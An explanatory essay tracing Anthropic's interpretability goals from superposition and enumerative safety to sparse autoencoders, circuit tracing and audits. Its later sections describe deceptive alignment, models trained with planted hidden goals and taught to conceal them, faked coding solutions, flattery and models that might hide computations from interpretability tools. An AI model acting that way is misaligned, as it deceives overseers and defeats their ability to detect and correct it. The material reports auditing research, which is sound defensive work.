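# Anthropic's early hopes for interpretability, measured against later results

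## What Anthropic hoped for in 2022 and 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into parts and steps that people can understand. Programmers write ordinary software as source code that other programmers can read. A neural network instead comes from a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, which leaves its developers with a working system but no readable account of why it works.

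Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has studied interpretability since its early days. In 2022 and 2023 its researchers hoped that a complete inventory of the concepts inside a network might one day support very strong claims, such as that a model will never deliberately deceive people. They also hoped for a way to inspect models for faults that ordinary testing misses. By 2025 the company's chief executive was describing the goal as an "MRI for AI". The researchers hedged their early hopes heavily, so judging how those hopes have fared requires knowing exactly what they were.

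### Features, circuits and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a concept or property that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another represented royalty.

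A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave the example of a car detector in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. This neuron takes its input from earlier neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights, which set the strength of each connection, make it respond when windows appear at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah believed there was no simpler explanation of this neuron.

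The example is easy because each neuron in it stands for one thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in language models most do. The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, showed this happening in networks small enough to analyse completely.

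The smallest case has two features and one neuron, so the network must compress two numbers into one and then recover both. It gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so the neuron's value is the first number minus the second. To recover the pair, it multiplies that value by the same two weights and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Input | Neuron's value | Before the ReLU | Output |
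|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When a network represents two features as opposite directions, it can recover either one if only that one is active. If both are active, they cancel and the network loses both, so whether the arrangement is useful depends on how often the features are active together. In Nanda's example in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, each feature is active 1% of the time, and the arrangement helps on about 2% of inputs and fails badly on 0.01%.

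Suppose each of the two features is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A network that uses its neuron only for the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of *p*/3. A network that shares the neuron between them makes errors only when both features are active, and its average squared error is *p*²/3. At *p* = 0.01, sharing cuts the error by a factor of a hundred.

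Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger toy models. They trained networks to pass 20 features through 5 dimensions. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, this network began to pack in extra ones, at first only less important ones. The changes came in sharp jumps, which the researchers compared to phase changes in physics. Networks could also compute with features compressed this way. One with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, although the straightforward method uses two neurons per feature.

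The researchers said it was very unclear how far any of this carries over to real networks. There was still good reason to suspect superposition in language models, because so many of the things these models know about come up rarely. Olah guessed that his name appears at most once in a hundred million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), yet many models know who he is. A network that reserved a neuron for every fact of that kind would need an enormous number of neurons.

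### The case for a complete list

The safety argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* starts from the kind of claim people would like to make about a model, such as that it will never manipulate people or deliberately deceive them. Testing cannot establish such a claim, because a tester can try only a finite number of inputs and the claim covers every possible input, including those unlike anything in the training data.

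A network's possible inputs are practically endless, but it handles all of them with the same set of features. A complete list of those features might therefore offer a way round checking every input, because anyone who had it could make claims about every feature. Elhage and colleagues wanted a universal quantifier (the logical term for "for all") over "the fundamental units of neural network computation". They called this a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist in a model.

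The list would also help with what they called "unknown unknowns". A tester has to have some idea of what to test for, but someone reading through the full list of features could find a dangerous one that nobody had imagined.

For the final safety check, Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model's features for deceptive behaviour "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". They explained in a footnote why finding no "deceptive behavior" feature was the wrong test: they expected any model that needs to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour as well. A model that can follow the plot of a spy novel, or warn someone about a scam, presumably has some notion of deceit. This matters for the later debate because even a perfect list of features would not be enough. The argument also needs a reliable account of how the features connect.

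Superposition obstructs the first half. In a network without it, each feature has its own neuron, so listing the neurons would list the features. With superposition, the neurons are mixtures of features, and there is no obvious place to look for the individual features or even a way to know how many there are. Researchers also can't find one feature, delete it and search what remains, because that requires all the feature directions to be at right angles, and in superposition they overlap. In the two-feature example, deleting the first feature's direction deletes the only neuron, and the second feature with it.

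Conversely, given the complete list of directions, a mathematical technique called compressed sensing could, with high probability, unfold the network's activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. Listing the features and undoing the superposition are therefore the same problem, and Elhage and colleagues called any method that solved it a "solution to superposition".

They saw three ways to get there. One was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on total activation was enough to do this. In a serious model, removing superposition would probably hurt performance a lot, because superposition lets a network behave like a much bigger one. The researchers wondered whether mixture-of-experts models might reduce this trade-off. These models activate only a few blocks of neurons for each input, so extra neurons require less computation.

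Another way was to leave the model as it is and find the feature directions afterwards. This doesn't hurt performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the problem is very large. For a large language model, the researchers imagined an algorithm having to break down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. Anthropic later took this approach, using a tool called the sparse autoencoder. The last option combined the other two by reducing superposition during training as far as possible without hurting performance, then decoding what was left.

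All three looked feasible for toy models, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that for large language models they "begin to look very difficult". The sharp jumps in their experiments gave them some hope, because they suggested that superposition can disappear completely under the right conditions. They were less hopeful about partial success. One can often make sense of a network on a narrow range of inputs, where the features that occur together barely interfere, but a safety claim has to hold on the full range and beyond it.

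### A guarantee and an audit

An older and looser hope than the complete list was that interpretability would help people find problems, whether or not it could ever prove there were none. Olah described this hope in *Interpretability*, which he wrote in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was inviting research proposals. His stated aim was to let auditors catch unanticipated safety problems.

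He divided a model's possible failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for the known ones and train them away, but he thought it was much less clear how to deal with the unknown ones. In the extreme case, a model might understand its training well enough to behave well during it and pursue other goals afterwards. He pointed out that software engineers rely on reading code as well as testing it, and a network's parameters are like a program that nobody has yet learned to read.

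Olah could point to a small success: an analysis of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, had found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and several other personal attributes. Research on bias had mostly focused on a couple of categories, such as race and gender. The analysis raised concerns that few people had thought to test for, without coming close to a complete inventory of the model.

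Superposition also makes audits harder. Olah wrote that an auditor will recognise bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but that it is harder to know what to conclude if a neuron for wheels, females and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls. Researchers had also reverse engineered little by then. They had worked out about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the best understood network of any consequence. The largest circuit they had reverse engineered contained about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than language models had at the time.

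Olah closed by inviting projects that could help catch unanticipated problems "or guarantee good behavior in unusual contexts". Both of these 2021 hopes appeared again in *Core views on AI safety*, the statement of research strategy that Anthropic published in March 2023. Anthropic wanted to do something like a "code review" of a model, to "identify unsafe aspects or else provide strong guarantees of safety". The company called this "a big, risky bet".

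Anthropic hoped interpretability would help show whether a model was really well behaved or deceptively aligned, which means that it behaves well on tests while holding other goals. If Anthropic's other methods worked, they would produce models that behaved well even on very hard tests, including traps that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. But either kind of model could pass those tests. Anthropic wrote that telling the two apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

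"Nearly impossible" was perhaps too strong. In an online discussion of the strategy, Olah himself defended an alternative to interpretability, testing models from the outside, because a model might try to deceive people before it was any good at it, and researchers could catch the first clumsy attempts. He also said there that interpretability was high-risk and might well not succeed in time to matter.

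Interpretability was one of several kinds of safety research Anthropic pursued, alongside work on supervising models that outperform their supervisors and on training models to follow approved steps. The company divided the future into scenarios, from those in which existing safety methods are nearly enough to those in which the safety problem has no solution. It considered interpretability its best bet in what it called "medium-hard scenarios", and promised to change direction if other work came to look more promising.

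Olah (2023) described the ambition most frankly in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023. For safety, he wrote, people want to make claims like "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually measures average performance over familiar data. He suggested that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to cover, in some sense, everything the model does. He called the plan a "north star" for the team's research, but he also gave it "a significant chance of not working" and described the idea as vague and highly speculative.

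Olah saw two main obstacles, superposition and the size of modern models. In the February talk he had said that superposition worried him more. A rare feature might lie along a direction that nobody had examined, and the model might behave completely differently when that feature became active. He was fairly optimistic about size. Features seem to come in families, such as curve detectors for each orientation, and a researcher who understands one member largely understands the rest. AI systems might also do some of the work, but Olah was uneasy about trusting one AI to judge whether another was safe.

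His worry about the rare, unexamined feature is a reason to judge the two hopes separately. A guarantee requires finding every feature, because the one missing feature could be the one that matters. An audit is useful if it finds any faults, and an auditor with 90% of a model's features might find a great many, even though having those features would barely strengthen the case for a guarantee. Nobody knows how to interpret an audit that finds nothing, but audits can be useful long before the science is complete, and even if it is never completed.

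### "Enumerative safety" and its critics

The guarantee soon became known as enumerative safety. The idea came from Anthropic, but the name seems to have come from elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues wrote of enumerating over features but did not use the phrase in their strategy section. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defines it in his glossary as understanding every feature in a model and checking them for undesirable behaviour such as deception. He describes the idea as ambitious and does not say who named it. By the summer of 2023, critics were attributing the phrase to him. That September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credited enumerative safety to Elhage and colleagues and called it an "ambitious dream". Both attributions could be right if the critics meant the wording and the paper meant the idea. Nanda is the most likely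 source of the wording, but this is not proven.

The critics of 2023 thought the strategy hopeless, and three of their objections deserve an answer.

The first is that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. This is a fair point against the crude search for bad features, but Elhage and colleagues had already made it in their footnote a year earlier. They had moved from asking which features exist to asking which circuits those features were part of.

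A harder objection is that danger lies in high-level abilities, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation. Such awareness might draw on knowledge of the date, the model's location and what its users need. This knowledge is harmless and useful, and removing it would make the model worse at its job. The footnote partly addresses this objection, since a claim about circuits is a claim about combinations. But whoever specifies circuits X, Y and Z must already know which combinations are dangerous, so the method loses much of its promise against unknown unknowns. The critics added that a system can deceive people even though no part of it is deceptive, through the way its parts interact with one another and with the outside world. For example, it might act on instructions that it looks up in a book, and an inventory of the network would not include the book.

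The last objection is that nobody can say precisely what a feature is, so nobody could know when a list of them was complete. The footnote does not answer this. Elhage and colleagues said they were not confident in any definition. They offered three candidates and worked with the idea that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. In February 2023, Olah told his audience that he believed features were the fundamental units of a network's computation but did not know how to define that properly. He thought the confusion could be productive, as it often has been in mathematics, where good definitions tend to arrive late. That attitude is reasonable for a research programme but a poor basis for a guarantee. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* goes further, arguing that the plan to check every feature assumes a strong view of what features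 are, and that the strong versions of that view are probably false.

One of the sharpest critics of 2023 later withdrew some of his criticism. Sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected, and he came to think that a full list of features might be feasible, and might even be where interpretability ends up. He still could not see how to get from such a list to a safety argument. His example was a model with a hidden trigger, which behaves normally until a particular cue appears. If researchers built their list from data without the cue, he expected the list to contain no feature for the deception.

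## Could all the features be listed?

By October 2023, when Anthropic published its first serious attempt to list features, it had given up on training models without superposition. Its researchers had even tried allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that a neuron could still respond to several unrelated things.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a small calculation to show why training can make one neuron respond to several features. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each of which determines a different next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three words equal probability. Its average loss, the usual measure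 of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always gives two words equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours this second arrangement.

The team did not change the model and looked for the feature directions afterwards. They used a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder, partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the model cannot access.

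### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a list of activations, *x*, and computes a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in its dictionary. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Its decoder stores a direction *dᵢ* for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's number *fᵢ*, adds up the results along with a constant, and so produces a reconstruction, *x̂*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on a commercial model, training minimises the average of

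‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. With this term alone, a large dictionary could reproduce the activations perfectly using meaningless directions. The second term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. Including the length of *dᵢ* prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making the feature strengths tiny and the directions long.

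The sparsity penalty λ*f* also distorts the result. If a single feature has true strength *a* and the autoencoder estimates it as *f*, the loss (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength of every feature and drops the faintest ones. Templeton and colleagues believed this shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

Suppose a model represents "red" and "car" as directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Listing them separately gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but a single "red car" direction halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary may therefore gain a "red car" entry even if the model has no such feature.

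### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues began with a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096. One feature in that dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded similarly.

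To find out whether such features were typical, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons make sense only when they activate strongly. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the neurons' benefit to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

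One result gave some support to the hope of finding "unknown unknowns", features that nobody would have thought to test for. The dictionary had three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into readable text.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the model's midpoint. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They called a feature dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

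| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 active features per token on average. The 79% in the earlier paper isn't comparable because it measures prediction. The features were often abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

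Anthropic's researchers used Claude 3 Opus to check whether a feature's supposed concept was present when the feature was active. For strong activations of the features they examined closely, it nearly always was. They had much more trouble determining whether a feature is active every time its concept appears, which anyone who wants to use the feature as an alarm also needs to know.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested how completely its dictionaries of features covered what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of individual streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the text exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live features.

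### Dark matter

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote of an autoencoder that had "resolved 13 million features". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the figure as over 30 million in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Both probably meant the largest Sonnet dictionary, with Olah counting only the live features and Amodei counting every entry. Olah didn't explain his count, and the small gap between 12 and 13 million could come from a different sample of text. His number is more useful because more than 20 million entries in that dictionary appeared to do nothing.

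Olah thought even 13 million features were "only scratching the surface". The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and which streets cross. He supposed each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the dictionary misses a similar share of the rest of Claude's knowledge, the full list is at least a hundred times longer, which is 1.3 billion features or more. Amodei likewise wrote of a billion or more concepts, even in a small model.

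The frequency pattern leads to similar numbers. If Olah's name appears at most once in a hundred million tokens, as he had guessed, a dictionary would need around a hundred million live features to be likely to include one for him. Something that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion features.

Olah compared these rare features to dark matter, and suggested that they might be the vast majority of features and that some might be impossible to recover. He considered them less important because they are uncommon. That is true if the aim is to explain most of what a model does, but not if it is a guarantee. Computation is also an obstacle. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that getting every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

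The estimate could still be far too high, because a model may not need a separate feature for each thing it knows. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A model could likewise represent a coffee shop by combining features for a street, a neighbourhood and a type of business. That would shorten the list but wouldn't help the safety argument much, since a model could also represent a dangerous concept as a combination that isn't on the list.

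### Is there one true list?

These estimates all depend on there being a definite set of features to count, but dictionaries of different sizes divide the same model differently. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same splitting in their one-layer model, where features also merged, so they didn't form a strict tree.

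"Towards Monosemanticity" proposed that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. There was some evidence that the features were more than an accident of training. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart there, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. But the "red car" problem gives a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries must converge on the model's own concepts, because the loss rewards features that combine several concepts.

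*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reported a more awkward result. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers tested whether the description helped the model pick out where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

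*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares findings of this kind to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the emotions of the people shown. Faulty statistics had produced the result.

The comparison makes sparse autoencoders look a little worse than they are. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random networks were mostly simple and tied to a single token, whereas those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had also shuffled their model's weights, and could make little sense of the resulting features apart from the single-token ones. A random network also has no counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, in which changing the feature changed the model's output. But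 the random networks do undermine the use of a high average score as evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned.

A list of directions may also not quite be a list of concepts, because the meaning of a direction may change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He built these vectors deliberately, and models may rarely use anything like them.

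### What an incomplete dictionary is good for

Even an incomplete dictionary could be useful if it did some practical job better than simpler tools. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda led, reported disappointing results on one such job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance, was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

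This is strong evidence against using a dictionary when one already knows what to look for and has plenty of labelled examples. The case against it may be weaker when there are only a few examples. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features, and most of those probes failed to steer the model as intended, including in cases where the features succeeded. The evidence on steering is still unsettled. AxBench found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, while the later *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can do better.

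The better argument for partial dictionaries is that they can suggest what to look for. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. It claimed that it had, though a model of this kind cannot do that. They noticed a feature for internal conflict among those active just before the answer. When they turned it up to twice its highest natural value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. A probe for internal conflict might have worked too, but someone would first have had to think of training one.

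This kind of search is laborious. Anthropic has found that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. Researchers in its fellowship programme have tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation to leave less to read.

### From features to circuits

The 2022 argument also required an account of how features connect. Anthropic's main attempt to provide one was circuit tracing, which it published in March 2025.

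The method replaces the model's neurons with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing its activations, so they stand in for the computation itself. Researchers run a prompt through this substitute and hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. This lets them calculate how much each feature contributed to every later one. They remove the weak links to get a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer, then test it by changing the same features in the original model.

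In the best-known example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Understanding a graph took hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Because the method holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error.

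The connections between features reveal things that a list of features misses. On its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes features that look alike, such as two for "green", but lead to entirely different later features, so only one may affect the answer to a given prompt. But each graph of these connections covers a single prompt, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to make a safety claim about every prompt.

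### Back to neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether researchers had needed dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from a model's own neurons could be as compact as those built from autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. The rest represented additional interpretable concepts but varied from one training run to the next.

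In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on some of those examples. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function if the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted separately.

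In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. It is unclear how general this result is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

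These results are hard to reconcile with the median score of 0 that neurons received in 2023. The models are different, and the newer studies concentrate on strong activations, where neurons have always looked easier to interpret. A two-part study from Anthropic's fellowship programme offers another possible explanation: researchers had paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to the effects of its firing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper.

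In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the second half of the study, tested neurons on safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had done worse than probes.

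These findings weaken, but do not overturn, the 2022 expectation of Elhage and colleagues that neurons would be mixtures of an unknown number of features. If most neurons are readable, the neurons themselves provide a complete list of the model's parts, and its length is known. Superposition may still matter in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that it occurs in the neurons but expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater.

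The hard part of a guarantee would then be describing what every neuron does on every input, including weak activations that barely affect average loss but might matter in a rare case. Combinations of neurons would also remain a problem. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons are generally related to the fact. A tendency to deceive might involve just as many neurons, and they might not be as easy to recognise.

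## The "MRI" goal of 2025 and audits of models with planted flaws

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a goal that did not require a complete list of features, which was still far off. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wanted a "brain scan" for AI models with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues". Developers would use it to look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, flaws that let users get round a model's safeguards, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. They would use it alongside their training methods, much as a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again to see whether it is working. Amodei thought formal scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

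Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose even very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The company's target was earlier, presumably because he feared there might not be that much time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

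The essay keeps some of the older ambition. Amodei wrote of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, and suggested that looking inside models might let developers block every jailbreak, or trick for getting past the safeguards. But he also wrote that the race between interpretability and AI progress was not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. That reasoning applies to finding problems but not to guaranteeing that a model has none.

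### What a clean scan would mean

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, and that a scan catches 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a flaw. The scan catches 80 of these, so 920 models get a clean result, including the 20 flawed models it missed. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%, which is a worthwhile reduction but doesn't rule out a flaw.

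The 80% is also hard to establish. Researchers can measure it only on models whose flaws they already know, so the figure applies to those kinds of flaw. If the scan catches only 20% of some unfamiliar kind of flaw, and 10% of models have that kind, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has it from 10% to about 8%.

A scan also becomes less informative if developers train against it. In a footnote, Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so they can check the finished model fairly. If a developer penalises a model whenever the scan detects signs of deception, the model might become honest, or it might still deceive in ways the scan no longer detects, and the developer couldn't tell which from the scan. Amodei therefore advised developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results.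 He also warned against consulting the scan too often during a training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. This advice conflicts somewhat with his comparison to a doctor who scans, treats and scans again, because each round of treatment makes the next scan a slightly less independent check.

Nanda replied in May 2025 that current lines of research, both in interpretability and in tests that look only at a model's behaviour, would not produce a highly reliable way to find deception in a superintelligent system. He argued that interpretability tools miss things, and that researchers can't tell how much because they have no known correct answers to check against. A search that finds no circuit for deception may have overlooked one, and he did not know whether ruling deception out would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. A clever enough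 model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not read them. He still considered interpretability worth funding as one of several imperfect layers of defence, and was more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. He was unsure how far his pessimism would hold if AI systems did thousands of years' worth of interpretability research.

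Nanda wrote his reply to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then added a correction, saying that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim in his essay and that Nanda himself had once believed it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable detection must be. Nanda tentatively suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the example above, a clean scan would leave a 0.1% chance of a flaw only if the scan caught about 99% of flaws. A scan that detects "most model problems" could fall far short of that and still be useful.

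### One hidden goal

Researchers plant known flaws in models so they can measure how often auditors find them. Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025, using a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had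 to discover that the model's underlying goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them identified the goal. Amodei wrote that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

Anthropic got a clearer idea of how much credit those tools deserved by giving the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent working alone found the goal 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this audit while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high. Both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training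 data were key to finding the goal.

The interpretability tool that helped the agents was a sparse autoencoder whose training data had included the invented documents. The agents failed when they had an autoencoder trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested that the first autoencoder might have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data. The critic of enumerative safety who imagined a model with a hidden trigger had a similar worry.

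A real developer has the training data, so a good way to search it would still be useful. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data responsible for a real flaw might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. An auditor would then have nothing obvious to search for.

### Fifty-six planted flaws

One model with one hidden goal is a narrow test. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They chose 14 flaws, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each flaw in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method showed the model examples of good concealment,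 and the harsher one also penalised confessions. Models trained on documents admitted their flaw on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the harsher method.

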